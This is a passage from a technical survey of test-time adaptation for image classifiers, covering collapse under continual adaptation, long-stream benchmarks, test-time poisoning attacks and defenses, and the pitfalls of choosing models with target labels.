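ADAPT does this for CLIP, and Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Backpropagation-Free Test-Time Adaptation via Probabilistic Gaussian Alignment*. It models the features of each class c as a bell-shaped cloud with its own mean μ_c and a covariance Σ that all classes share. For features z, the class with the highest likelihood is the one with the smallest

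(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

a distance that allows for the spread of the data. As images arrive, ADAPT updates the means with simple arithmetic.

Suppose two classes have means of 0 and 4 on one feature, and fog moves them to 2 and 6. A foggy image of the first class with a value of 3 is closer to 4 than to 0, so the old means give the wrong label, while the new means give the right one. But ADAPT has to estimate the new means without labels, so misclassified images can shift its estimates in the wrong direction. It uses CLIP's original knowledge of the classes and a store of past examples to limit this.

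### When adaptation helps, harms or does nothing

Guha Majumdar and Saha's CIFAR-10-C study gives the most detailed breakdown of Tent's gains. Tent raised accuracy by an average of 13.3 points, but recomputing the statistics alone raised it by 12.2. Minimizing entropy added only about one point, far less than the nine points it adds in the ImageNet-C table above. A method's gain over the unadapted model can therefore be much larger than the part that comes from its loss.

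Tent's advantage over recomputed statistics was largest where the model was weakest. On the most severe impulse noise, accuracy was 27.1% without adaptation, 63.7% with recomputed statistics and 67.0% with Tent. Recomputed statistics did worse than no adaptation in seven mild conditions, and Tent also did worse in six of them. Tent's largest loss was only 1.1 points, on the mildest brightness change, where recomputed statistics lost 0.8.

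In a test on six corruptions, Tent's accuracy rose from 83.8% with batches of 32 to 85.1% with batches of 128, then fell slightly to 84.8% with batches of 512. Larger batches give better statistics but fewer updates for the same number of images, which may explain the decline.

EATA's accuracy differed by an average of only 0.09 points from that of recomputing the statistics alone. Guha Majumdar and Saha suggest that EATA's filters leave too few images to learn from. The study's settings probably caused this. It skipped any image whose prediction had a similarity above 0.05 to the running average of predictions. Niu and colleagues use that threshold for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, but use 0.4 for CIFAR-10. With ten equally common classes, the running average is close to 10% for each class, so every prediction has a similarity of at least 0.32 to it. A threshold of 0.05 would therefore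 reject nearly every image after the first batch. The study also set the penalty on drift 2,000 times as high as Niu and colleagues did for CIFAR-10. When Niu and colleagues tested EATA with their own settings and a different network, it cut the average error on CIFAR-10-C from 28.4% to 19.7%, slightly better than Tent's 20.2%.

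## Why do models that keep adapting collapse?

Models that keep adapting collapse because each update changes the model that produces the next pseudo-labels, so one mistake can cause more. In the previous section, a long run of Tent updates on one kind of image first raised accuracy and then lowered it. In continual test-time adaptation, the kind of image also changes, and there are no labels to show when accuracy has started to fall.

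### How one mistake leads to the next

In one of the two-class examples from the previous section, two of three class B images had negative scores, and Tent lowered the shift b until the model labeled all three A. The loop doesn't stop there:

1. Each update makes the wrong predictions more confident and the correct one less so, which makes the next update larger. The first three lower b by 0.33, 0.41 and 0.50.
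2. With b at −1.24, a new class B image that the original model would have scored 1.2 scores −0.04. The model labels it A and learns from that label too.
3. If enough images like these follow, the model labels nearly everything A.

Entropy falls throughout, so it gives no warning.

Collapse can also start when most predictions are correct. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) ran Tent on a small model with two input features and two classes. One direction in the data separated the classes, and the shift added noise mostly at right angles to it. Accuracy rose and stayed high under moderate noise, but under stronger noise it rose at first and then fell, because Tent began to amplify the noise. Large values make predictions confident whether or not those values carry information about the class. The weights grew continually in both the small model and a real network, but in the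 real network the growth became obvious only after accuracy had collapsed.

### When the theory predicts collapse

Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, analyze a classifier simple enough to follow exactly. Each input is a single number, and the two classes form bell curves with means μ₀ and μ₁. The classifier starts with the correct means. After each batch it updates its estimate for class 0:

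μ̂ ← (1 − α) μ̂ + α · (average of the inputs it labeled 0).

Let ε be the share of inputs labeled 0 that really belong to class 1, D the distance between the true means, and d the distance from μ̂ to μ₁. If the mislabeled inputs are typical of class 1, the average of the inputs labeled 0 lies (1 − ε)D from μ₁. The estimate therefore moves toward class 1 whenever

ε > 1 − d/D.

Suppose the means are 0 and 2 and the classes are equally common. At the start d equals D, so any positive ε moves the estimate. If ε stays at 10%, the estimate stops at 0.2. The model collapses only if ε keeps rising. This tends to happen because moving the estimate from 0 to 0.2 moves the midpoint between the two means from 1 to 1.1, which leaves more of class 1 on the wrong side. At the end, ε is 50%, the estimate is 1, and the model assigns all the data to class 0.

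The condition doesn't depend on the step size α, so a smaller α slows the drift but doesn't reverse it. This matters for the methods below that rely on slow averages.

Hoang and colleagues simulated this with 6,000 inputs in batches of 10. When they relabeled 10% of the correctly identified class 1 inputs as class 0 at every step, the two classes merged. Without the relabeling, the classifier stayed accurate, even though the bell curves overlap so much that it gets about 16% of inputs wrong. Those mistakes occur in both directions and involve inputs near the boundary. One-sided mistakes are more dangerous, and a stream dominated by a few classes can produce them. Hoang and colleagues assume the one-sided mistakes without explaining where they come from, and nobody can compute ε without labels.

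The theory also implies that similar classes merge first, since D is smaller for them. Hoang and colleagues saw this in a network that adapted to CIFAR-10-C 20 times. By the end, it classified almost every animal as a deer and vehicles as airplanes. Pairs of classes with similar features in the source model were more likely to merge.

### Forgetting is a separate problem

Unlike error accumulation, forgetting doesn't require wrong predictions. A road model could adapt to a month of night driving with every pseudo-label correct and still get worse at clear daylight, because it uses the same weights for both. Training on true labels would therefore stop error accumulation but not forgetting. Maharana and colleagues point out that in this setting, the model loses the source performance that people checked before deployment.

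The negative flip rate measures some of the damage. It is the share of inputs that the unadapted model labels correctly and the adapted model gets wrong. If adaptation corrects 100 of 1,000 predictions and makes 40 correct ones wrong, accuracy rises by 6 points while the negative flip rate is 4%. Both forgetting and error accumulation can raise this rate. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, found cases where the rate rose with every pass through the data while accuracy was still high, which suggests that a long enough stream would cause collapse.

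### Averaged teachers, random restoration and flat minima

CoTTA, the 2022 method that started most of the work on continual adaptation, has safeguards against both problems. For each batch:

1. A teacher labels the images. If the source model is unsure about them, CoTTA averages the teacher's predictions over 32 altered copies of each image.
2. The student takes a step toward the teacher's predictions.
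3. The teacher's weights move 0.1% of the way toward the student's.
4. Each of the student's weights has a 0.1% chance of returning to its source value.

The averaging makes pseudo-labels steadier, and the random restoration is meant to limit forgetting. Over 1,000 steps, each weight has a 63% chance of being restored to its source value at least once.

The right restoration rate depends heavily on the data. When Sójka and colleagues ran CoTTA on 20 repetitions of CIFAR-10-C, raising the rate from 0.1% to 10% increased accuracy from 56.0% to 73.1%. On 20 repetitions of ImageNet-C, the same change reduced accuracy from 52.8% to 29.0%, and removing restoration gave 53.5%. A user without target labels could not tell which rate to choose.

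SAR (2023) tries to prevent harmful updates instead of undoing them. It uses EATA's entropy threshold to skip uncertain images, which can produce large, misleading gradients. It then looks for weights where entropy is low and also stays low nearby:

min over θ of max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ r of H(x; θ + Δ).

SAR moves the weights a short distance r in the direction that raises entropy fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the weights as they were before the move. This favors flat minima, where one bad update changes the predictions less. SAR also uses entropy to decide when to restore the model.

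### Streams in which similar images arrive together

A camera on a highway may see almost nothing but cars and trucks for an hour. Batches like these distort recomputed normalization statistics, as an earlier section explained. They also bias the updates toward the few classes present, which produces the one-sided mistakes described in the theory above.

NOTE (2022) computes normalization statistics separately for each image, so neighboring frames don't affect them, and it trains on a memory of past images that it keeps balanced across classes. RoTTA (2023) also keeps a balanced memory. It weights each stored image by age, updates its normalization statistics with a running average, and trains a student to match an averaged teacher. Both methods balance their memories using predicted labels, so wrong predictions can leave the memories unbalanced. For example, once a model stops predicting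 "bicycle", no new images are stored under that label.

LAME (2022) leaves the network unchanged and adjusts only its outputs. Within each batch, it chooses labels that stay close to the network's predictions but are similar for images with similar features. If the network labels nine frames "bus" and a very similar tenth frame "truck", LAME will probably change the tenth to "bus". It carries nothing over to the next batch, so errors can't accumulate.

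Hoang and colleagues tested these ideas on streams in which images of the same class arrive close together and the sequence of corruptions repeats 20 times. They also tested TRIBE, which adds the source model as a third network alongside a teacher and student. The table shows the error on the first and last visits.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, first | CIFAR-10-C, last | ImageNet-C, first | ImageNet-C, last |
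|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | 43.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| LAME | 31.1% | 31.1% | 80.9% | 80.9% |
| CoTTA | 82.2% | 89.3% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| EATA | 81.6% | 89.4% | 60.4% | 99.0% |
| RoTTA | 24.6% | 70.3% | 68.3% | 99.6% |
| TRIBE | 15.3% | 18.0% | 63.6% | 99.9% |

EATA, RoTTA and TRIBE would have done well in a test with only one pass through ImageNet-C. RoTTA's error even fell to 61.8% on the third visit before rising. LAME stayed stable on both datasets but gained only about one point on ImageNet-C, where the source model's predictions are so poor that adjusting them helps little.

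### A stream of 7.5 million images

Repeating the same images could cause problems of its own, so Press and colleagues built a long benchmark that doesn't repeat the same sequence. Continually Changing Corruptions, or CCC, applies two ImageNet-C corruptions to every image and changes them gradually, with no abrupt switches. Every 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images, either the first corruption weakens or the second strengthens by a quarter of a severity level. Once the first has disappeared, a third begins.

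The researchers also kept the difficulty constant, so that a drop in accuracy would reflect the adapting model rather than harder images. They measured an unadapted ResNet-50 on 463 million corrupted images, then chose paths along which its accuracy stays near 34%, 17% or 2%. With three speeds and three orderings for each difficulty, CCC has 27 runs. Each contains 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the usual concatenation of ImageNet-C corruptions. These are the average accuracies at medium difficulty:

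| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unadapted model | 17.3% |
| Recomputed statistics | 27.9% |
| Tent | 1.4% |
| Conjugate pseudo-labels | 0.2% |
| CoTTA | 7.7% |
| EATA without its weight penalty | 1.1% |
| EATA | 35.4% |
| EATA without its weight penalty, reset every 1,000 steps | 38.9% |

Random guessing would score 0.1%. EATA was the only earlier method that updates weights to score higher than the unadapted ResNet-50 at all three difficulty levels. Its penalty on drift prevented collapse, since the same method collapsed without it.

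The last row is RDumb, a deliberately simple baseline. It uses EATA's filters and entropy loss, and restores the source weights every 1,000 steps, where each step is a batch of 64 images. This works because adaptation is fast. On corruptions set aside for tuning, accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images, or 200 steps, and then fell more slowly than it had risen, so most of each 1,000-step cycle is close to the peak.

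EATA's penalty was less reliable with other networks. On medium CCC, a vision transformer scored 42.0% unadapted, 38.5% with EATA and 50.2% with resets. On the shorter concatenation of ImageNet-C, however, EATA had beaten the unadapted transformer, 44.4% to 40.1%. Doubling the penalty cut accuracy on CCC to 16.5%. These results may understate EATA's performance, because Press and colleagues estimated which parameters matter from the first 2,000 images of the stream, whereas the original code uses clean images.

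Small datasets can hide collapse. In the same study, Tent did not collapse on CIFAR-10-C even after 100 million images. But Sójka and colleagues measured an accuracy of 20.1% for Tent over 20 repetitions of CIFAR-10-C, compared with 56.5% without adaptation. Different step sizes may explain the disagreement, which shows that a stable result under one setting may not hold under another.

### Why an averaged teacher only delays collapse

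The 2026 survey by Maharana and colleagues reports better results for the teacher-student methods. It found that Tent's error passes 50% after ten rounds of the CIFAR-10-C sequence, while CoTTA and RoTTA stay stable. On ten rounds of Cityscapes to ACDC, the unadapted SegFormer-B5 scores 56.7%, Tent 54.2%, CoTTA 59.3%, and the newer Hybrid-TTA 62.2%.

Maharana and colleagues also warn that the standard tests make these methods look better than they are. The corruptions always come in the same order, which a method can exploit. The usual batches of 200 images with a random mix of classes help keep an averaged teacher stable. Few methods have results for streams where conditions change at irregular intervals, and those results are generally worse.

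Longer tests show that the stability often doesn't last. After n steps, an averaged teacher's weights are

θ_teacher(n) = mⁿ θ(0) + (1 − m) Σ m^(n−i) θ_student(i),

with the sum running over steps i from 1 to n. With the usual m = 0.999, the source weights θ(0) make up 37% of the teacher after 1,000 steps and 0.005% after 10,000. By then the teacher consists almost entirely of past students, including their mistakes, and it labels the data for the next student. A slower teacher with m = 0.9999 takes ten times as long to reach the same point. In the tests by Sójka and colleagues, CoTTA with this slower teacher did well over 20 repetitions of a corruption sequence but declined badly by 100.

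They propose updating only the teacher's normalization statistics, never its weights. The fixed teacher still makes mistakes, but the student's errors can't make it worse. The student can surpass the teacher by learning to give consistent answers for differently altered copies of an image. They tested this with CoTTA's loss alone, without its other safeguards. On one pass through ImageNet-C, accuracy was 27.3% with the averaged teacher and 28.8% with the fixed one. On CCC, it was 1.6% with the averaged teacher and 27.2% with the fixed one.

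The researchers then kept the teacher fixed in four complete methods, including CoTTA and RoTTA, and ran each on five long streams with two batch sizes. In 21 of the 40 cases, the original method ended at least one point below the unadapted model. With a fixed teacher, this happened in three cases.

### Adjusting to signs of drift

Some methods watch for signs of trouble and limit adaptation when they appear. PeTTA, the method of Hoang and colleagues, compares the current average features of each class, f, with their source averages, f₀:

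γ = 1 − exp(−(f − f₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (f − f₀)),

where Σ₀ describes the spread of the source features. When the features match, γ is 0, and it approaches 1 as they move apart. PeTTA multiplies the teacher's update rate by 1 − γ and a penalty on drift by γ. If the exponent reaches −2, for instance, γ is 0.86 and the teacher moves at 14% of its normal rate. A separate loss keeps the predictions close to those of the source model.

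On the repeating streams in the table above, PeTTA's final error was 23.0% on CIFAR-10-C and 60.2% on ImageNet-C, with no sign of collapse. A fixed penalty on the weights, without PeTTA's other parts, reduced the average error on ImageNet-C only from 93.4% to 92.9%. But results for PeTTA on CCC conflict. Hoang and colleagues report an error of 64% over 5.1 million images, compared with 83% for the unadapted model. Sójka and colleagues found an error of 86.6% over 7.5 million images, compared with 83.2% for the unadapted model. The longer stream alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since the error in the first study was not rising.

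ReservoirTTA (2025) addresses recurring conditions by grouping incoming images by style and keeping a separate adapted model for each group, so a car that enters fog again can use the model it adapted last time. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that, in one test, ReservoirTTA's accuracy rose from 31.5% on the first visit to 36.6% on the second, then stayed near 37% through the twentieth. The method needs memory for several models and has to recognize a returning condition without labels, and each stored model still learns from its own predictions.

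Another approach is to reset only when the model seems unstable. Doloriel, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation via Entropy Sensitivity-Guidance in Strict Online Setting*, introduced SEGA for streams that arrive one image at a time. It works as follows:

1. Erase random blocks covering 10% and then 20% of the image, and record how much the entropy changes at each step. Entropies of 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 give an average change of 0.25.
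2. Keep a running average of this sensitivity and remember its lowest value.
3. After at least 50 images, restore the source weights whenever the running average exceeds seven times its lowest value.
4. Once enough images have arrived for comparison, skip updates on the 20% with the lowest sensitivity.

The idea is that an overconfident model's predictions change sharply when part of the image disappears. With a vision transformer on ImageNet-C, SEGA had the lowest error in its comparison, 37.1%. Doloriel and colleagues observed that resets happened close to rises in error, but they don't claim that high sensitivity causes collapse. Their ImageNet-C stream has 75,000 images, a hundredth as many as a CCC run, although the numbers of updates are closer because the model updates on single images.

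Maharana and colleagues describe a related approach, on-demand adaptation, which updates the model only after detecting a significant shift. This saves computation and leaves fewer opportunities for bad updates, but the detector could miss changes as gradual as those in CCC.

### Which safeguards hold over long streams?

Sójka and colleagues provide the broadest recent comparison. The table shows accuracy with batches of 64 images and a random mix of classes.

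| Method | CIFAR-10-C, 20 times | ImageNet-C, 20 times | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | 56.5% | 18.0% | 16.8% |
| Recomputed statistics | 79.1% | 31.4% | 27.3% |
| SAR | 79.2% | 39.9% | 22.3% |
| EATA | 61.6% | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| CoTTA | 56.0% | 52.8% | 8.3% |
| CoTTA with a fixed teacher | 68.3% | 35.4% | 26.3% |
| RoTTA | 82.3% | 13.2% | 1.1% |
| RoTTA with a fixed teacher | 79.7% | 32.9% | 21.7% |
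| Resets every 1,000 steps | 81.1% | 41.7% | 37.0% |

Averaged teachers, random restoration and balanced memories are not reliable on their own. CoTTA has the best score on ImageNet-C, but its accuracy there was 3.8% with batches of 10, and it collapses on CCC. SAR avoids collapse here, but on CCC it does worse than recomputing the statistics without changing the weights. EATA does well with this network and these mixed batches, but it failed on the transformer and on the streams sorted by class.

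A fixed teacher is much safer than an averaged one, but it lowers CoTTA's accuracy on ImageNet-C by 17 points. On CCC, none of the four methods with a fixed teacher did better than recomputing statistics alone at this batch size. The fixed teacher also recomputes its statistics, which may account for much of the improvement over the unadapted model.

Regular resets have the best record. They were the only safeguard that beat recomputed statistics on all five of the study's long streams at both batch sizes. They also held up on the class-sorted streams of Hoang and colleagues, with final errors of 32.4% on CIFAR-10-C and 73.1% on ImageNet-C. Hoang and colleagues describe resetting after 1,000 images instead of 1,000 batches, which would have left the model little time to adapt. A reset limits how long errors can accumulate, whatever their cause, but it can't make the updates between resets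 useful. On the hardest version of CCC, one transformer's accuracy was 9.3% without adaptation and 8.0% with adaptation and resets.

Sójka and colleagues object that accuracy drops sharply after each reset and that users have to choose the interval between resets. The interval seems to matter little, at least on corruptions. When Press and colleagues tried intervals from 500 to 2,000 steps, accuracy varied only between 46.0% and 46.7%. The drop is a more serious problem. At 30 frames a second, a model processing a car's camera feed would reset about every 36 minutes and take about 7 minutes to return to its best accuracy. Most of the drop could be avoided if a second copy started from the source weights and adapted before taking over, but the car would have to run two models while the copy adapted.

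## Can someone attack an adapting model through its inputs?

Yes, an attacker's inputs can change an adapting model's predictions for other people, because the model adjusts itself using each input. With a fixed model, someone can alter an image so that the model mislabels it, but predictions on other people's images stay the same. Submitting inputs designed to make an adapting model err on other people's inputs is called test-time poisoning. The attacker doesn't need to control the training data or alter the victim's images. Some methods collapse without an attacker, as the previous section described, but an attacker can cause errors much faster and can sometimes choose which ones.

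If a model recomputes its normalization statistics for each batch, malicious images change the predictions for the other images in that batch but not in later ones. If the model updates its weights, the damage carries over to later batches until a reset or further updates remove it. Tent does both, so malicious images affect their own batch through the statistics and later batches through the learned scales and shifts.

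The threat is greatest for a prediction service that processes images from many users together. If a car adapts only to images from its own camera, a stranger would have to put something in front of the camera to affect its input.

### How one value moves a whole batch

The foggy channel from the section on normalization has a mean of 14 and a standard deviation of 2. If a batch contains 200 values and an attacker changes one from 14 to 414, the mean rises by 400/200, to 16, and the standard deviation rises to about 28. Ordinary values of 12, 14 and 16, which should become −1, 0 and 1, now become −0.14, −0.07 and 0. When the network sets negative values to zero, it zeroes about 84% of the ordinary values instead of half. The differences among the rest shrink by a factor of 14.

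If m of n values are malicious and each lies L above the mean of the non-malicious values, they shift the overall mean by mL/n. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) point out in *MedBN* that this shift has no upper limit, even with one malicious value. In practice, pixels have a limited range and an attacker can't set a channel's values directly. The attacker has to search for images whose combined effect on many layers is harmful, and usually needs several such images.

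### The Distribution Invading Attack

In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) developed the Distribution Invading Attack, which mainly exploits the batch statistics. They assume a powerful attacker, such as a malicious insider, who knows the model's current weights and can read every other image in the batch. The attacker can't alter those images or see the training data, and doesn't need to know which adaptation method is in use.

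In the main tests, the attacker tried to make the model give one randomly chosen image a particular wrong label. The table shows how often this worked with batches of 200 images. Each range covers six adaptation methods.

| Malicious share of the batch | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | – | – | 58–81% |
| 5% | 23–26% | 26–47% | 93–99% |
| 10% | 46–55% | 72–94% | 100% |
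| 20% | 83–93% | 100% | – |

Methods that also update weights were only slightly harder to attack on ImageNet-C than recomputed statistics alone, once the malicious share reached 5%.

The attacker can also try to cause as many errors as possible. On ImageNet-C, making 10% of the batch malicious raised the error on the other images from 48% to 79% with recomputed statistics, and from 45% to 75% with Tent. The attacker can instead try to avoid attention. On CIFAR-10-C, with 20% of the batch malicious, one version still succeeded against its chosen image more than 75% of the time while lowering accuracy on the others by only about 2 points. On ImageNet-C, 32 malicious images in a batch of 200 were enough for the attack to succeed almost every time, even with changes almost too small to see.

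### Poisoning through a surrogate model

Cong, He and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, assume an attacker who knows much less. The attacker can't see the model's weights or even its answers, but knows roughly what kind of data it was trained on. That is enough to train a substitute, called a surrogate model, and create images that mislead it. Images that mislead one network often mislead another, so the attacker submits these images to the real model.

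Ten poisoned images cut the accuracy of a model that used test-time training from 76.2% to 41.8%. This method can update the network after every image and keep the changes, so ten poisoned images in a row can cause ten harmful updates, with no clean images in between to dilute their effect. When poisoned images made up a tenth of the stream, accuracy fell by only 6.1 points. Cong and colleagues also attacked Tent and two other methods, and found all of them generally vulnerable.

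### How realistic are these attacks?

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that both studies may exaggerate the danger. The Distribution Invading Attack requires the attacker to see the model's current weights and other users' images, which a cloud service doesn't normally reveal. Cong and colleagues' attacker submits all the poisoned inputs before ordinary use begins, but a real attacker's inputs would have to compete with other users'. Su and colleagues' attacker therefore knows only the original model and the answers to its own queries, and submits images only during normal use.

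They adapted the earlier attacks to these rules and designed two stronger ones. One produces images that leave the model as uncertain as possible among the wrong classes. The other produces images that the model confidently mislabels, with the mistakes spread over the classes. Both keep the images' features close to those of ordinary images, which helps the damage carry over to other users. These are the errors on other users' images from CIFAR-10-C, where the unadapted model's error is 43.8%:

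| Method | No attack | Distribution Invading Attack, adapted | Cong and colleagues' attack, adapted | Stronger of the two new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 19.7% | 26.0% | 33.8% | 73.9% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 18.9% | 23.4% | 45.2% |
| SAR | 18.9% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 26.8% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 17.7% | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 17.8% | 18.8% | 19.1% |

Su and colleagues conclude that adaptation methods are more robust than earlier work suggested. That is a fair description of CoTTA and ROID, which both average the model's weights over time, but not of Tent, which became much worse than the unadapted model. The attacks did less damage on ImageNet-C, where the worst one raised Tent's error from 63.5% to 78.0%, still below the unadapted model's 82.1%.

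In *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation*, Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues (2025) object to a different assumption, that the attacker knows the true labels of the other images. The Distribution Invading Attack uses these labels when it aims to cause as many errors as possible, but even an insider would see only the model's predictions. When 20% of the images were malicious, the attack with true labels raised the error on CIFAR-10-C from 20.0% to 34.1% for a model that recomputes its statistics. With predicted labels, the error rose only to 21.0%. The objection doesn't apply to the attack on a single chosen image, which needs only the wrong label that the attacker wants.

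Rifat and colleagues then built the Feature Collapse Attack, which needs no true labels. The attacker searches for malicious images that push the other images' features away from where they were before the update and from the average features of their predicted class. The attack raised the same error to 38.9%, more than the older attack achieved with true labels, and did about as well as the older attack on CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C. When the attacker knew the original weights but not the adapted ones, the error was still 36.0%.

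So it doesn't matter much whether the attacker knows the true labels or the model's current weights. Access to other users' images may matter more, because the Feature Collapse Attack still uses them to measure its effect. Su and colleagues' attacker works without that access but seems to need to supply many more images. *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) follows Su and colleagues in letting the attacker supply half of all inputs, which would be a large share for a busy public service.

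### Attacks that are hard to notice

An operator without labels can't measure accuracy but can monitor how often the model predicts each class. Earlier targeted attacks tend to shift predictions for similar images toward the attacker's chosen label, so that label becomes suspiciously common. In Nguyen and Nguyen's attack, the attacker's images instead make the model give the chosen label to any image with a trigger, such as a small patch, while predictions for other images stay much the same. The trigger may be a physical object that the victim's camera records. Backdoor attacks have the same effect but usually require tampering with the training data or the weights before deployment.

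The attacker knows the original model but not the adaptation method or anyone else's images, so they prepare by simulating mixed batches using only their own data. Changes that help the attack succeed nearly always make it easier to notice, and the attack method prioritizes success over avoiding detection.

When the attacker controlled half the inputs, the model gave the attacker's chosen label to 67% to 96% of images with a trigger on the two CIFAR datasets, and to 88% to 97% on ImageNet-C. Without the attack, Nguyen and Nguyen measured at most about 4%. The mix of predicted classes stayed much closer to normal than under the Feature Collapse Attack. When the attacker's share varied between 10% and 50% and was usually near the low end, average success fell to about 38%. The attack also somewhat changed the model's confidence and its consistency on altered images. Nguyen and Nguyen did not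 test monitors that track changes over time or inspect the features directly.

### When devices share their updates

In federated learning, many devices improve a shared model without pooling their data. Each device sends its weight changes to a server, which averages them and sends back the result. If the devices also adapt during use, poisoned inputs to one device can affect the models on the others through the averaged weights, even though the devices never share a batch.

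*FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) simulated ten devices, five of them malicious, with poison making up half of each malicious device's images. With Tent and simple averaging, accuracy on the honest devices fell from 81.2% to 78.0% on CIFAR-10-C and from 68.1% to 55.2% on CIFAR-100-C, the latter barely better than the unadapted model. CoTTA did worse under attack, falling to 74.8% and 50.7%, although it had resisted poison well in Su and colleagues' tests. Poison cannot explain all of that drop, because the honest devices' accuracy under CoTTA also fell by 3 to 5 points when devices shared nothing and poison could not have reached them.

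Even without an attack, sharing brought almost no benefit in this experiment. Devices that adapted alone with Tent scored 81.1% and 68.6%.

### Defenses

MedBN, Park and colleagues' defense, replaces the mean in each batch-normalization layer with the median. As long as malicious values are in the minority, the median stays within the range of the benign ones. In the example above, it stays at about 14. But MedBN still computes the variance by averaging squared distances, so one extreme value raises the standard deviation to about 28, and 12, 14 and 16 become −0.07, 0 and 0.07. The values above the median survive, as they should, but with very little contrast. Using medians for the spread as well gave a strong defense but reduced accuracy substantially. Park and colleagues describe MedBN's loss of accuracy as negligible.

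Their main tests assume an attacker who knows about the defense, and MedBN improved robustness in all of them. However, Rifat and colleagues found it largely ineffective when the attacker prepared the images on a copy of the model with ordinary batch normalization. Nguyen and Nguyen attribute this to the median, which doesn't move at all when most values change slightly. An attacker who works directly against MedBN therefore gets little guidance about which changes would help. The ordinary copy provides that guidance, and the resulting images also work against MedBN. In Nguyen and Nguyen's tests on CIFAR-10-C, MedBN lowered the attack's success rate only from 79–96% to 72–84%.

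Blending in the source statistics, which helps with small batches, also defends against attacks because an attacker can't change those statistics. Wu and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet-C began to fall only when the source statistics had a weight above 0.6. They also kept the source statistics in the last few layers, where the attack caused the largest shifts, which lowered accuracy by about 2 points. With 10% of the batch malicious, the two changes together cut the attack's success rate on an ordinary network from 100% to about 50%. At a source weight of 0.6, malicious images have to move the batch mean 2.5 times as far for the same effect, but an attacker who knows the weight can compensate by submitting more of them. The defense was less effective against the Feature Collapse Attack on CIFAR-10-C, where a source weight of 0.8 reduced the error of recomputed statistics only from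 38.9% to 34.2%, compared with 20.0% without an attack.

Starting from a network trained to resist adversarial images also helps, but only partly. Wu and colleagues found that it cut the attack's success on ImageNet-C by about 80% when 8 of 200 images were malicious. With 32 malicious images, the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time. Cong and colleagues tested this kind of training and three other defenses, including reducing the number of color levels in each image, and found none of them effective against surrogate-based poisoning. Adversarial training must also happen before deployment, so someone who receives a finished model can't use it.

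Filters that skip uncertain images, like EATA's, reduce accuracy slightly at most and often improve it. They offer weak protection against attacks because an attacker can make images that the model classifies confidently. Park and colleagues found that when 20% of a batch was malicious, malicious images still made up at least 15% of the images that passed the filters. Filters like EATA's also exclude images only from the weight update, so a rejected image still affects the batch statistics.

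The defenses with the best results so far limit how quickly or how far the weights can move. Su and colleagues started with plain entropy minimization on CIFAR-10-C and added defenses one at a time. The table shows the error under their two attacks.

| Defenses | Confident mistakes | High uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| Entropy filter | 46.2% | 35.9% |
| Filter, and consistent answers on altered copies | 24.0% | 20.1% |
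| Filter, consistent answers and averaged weights | 20.2% | 19.8% |

With all three defenses, the error under attack was close to the 19.7% that Tent gets without an attack. Most of the improvement came before weight averaging was added, particularly from training the model to give the same answer for an image and its altered copies. Randomly restoring source weights, as CoTTA does, helped by itself but gave no further improvement when combined with the other three.

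An attacker can partly get around these limits too. CoTTA reduced the success rate of Nguyen and Nguyen's attack to about 13%, but altering the malicious images in ordinary ways, such as blurring and cropping, raised it back to about 41%. Nguyen and Nguyen did not design their attack with weight averaging in mind, so an attack that was might succeed more often. Averaging also has a drawback that doesn't show up in short tests, since CoTTA did worse than the unadapted model on the long CCC streams in the previous section.

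Regular resets limit how long poisoned weights can last, but they don't protect the other images in a malicious batch. Separating users prevents one user's images from affecting another's predictions through either the weights or the batch. MEMO does this by resetting after every image, but it is slow. A service could instead give each customer separate batches and a separate copy of the adapted parameters. With Tent, these copies would take up little space, but each would learn from far fewer images, and customers who send only a few images at a time would get poor batch statistics.

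## How can anyone choose and judge a method without target labels?

Without target labels, people have to choose among models using substitute scores. The top-scoring model is usually not the best one, and it is sometimes worse than the unadapted model. Every method described so far has settings to tune, such as the weight of DANN's alignment loss, Tent's step size or the number of batches between resets, and someone also has to decide when to stop training. In ordinary machine learning, developers try many settings and keep the one with the highest accuracy on held-out labeled data, but in adaptation they have no target labels to measure that accuracy.

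Many researchers have used the target labels anyway, a practice known as oracle selection. Suppose an adaptation method is useless on average. The unadapted model scores 60% on the target, and five training runs with different settings give these results:

| Run | Source accuracy | Average entropy on the target | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 0.21 | 54% |
| 2 | 94% | 0.48 | 58% |
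| 3 | 92% | 0.55 | 60% |
| 4 | 91% | 0.40 | 63% |
| 5 | 90% | 0.37 | 65% |

The runs average 60%, but a paper that uses oracle selection reports run 5, a gain of 5 points. A user without labels who picks the run with the highest source accuracy gets run 2 and loses 2 points, and one who picks the run with the lowest entropy gets run 1 and loses 6. Run 5 may really be better than the unadapted model, but these users have no way to identify it.

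Trying more settings inflates the result further. If the settings had no effect and accuracy varied at random with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 5 runs would average 2.3 points above the mean, and the best of 100 would average 5 points above it.

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation: A Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2021) examined 49 papers from leading conferences. Of these, 35 had official code, and in 30 cases that code selected models using all the target labels. Six papers reported using one of three label-free methods, but the code for five used target labels and the code for the sixth used entropy.

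### How validators work and how they fail

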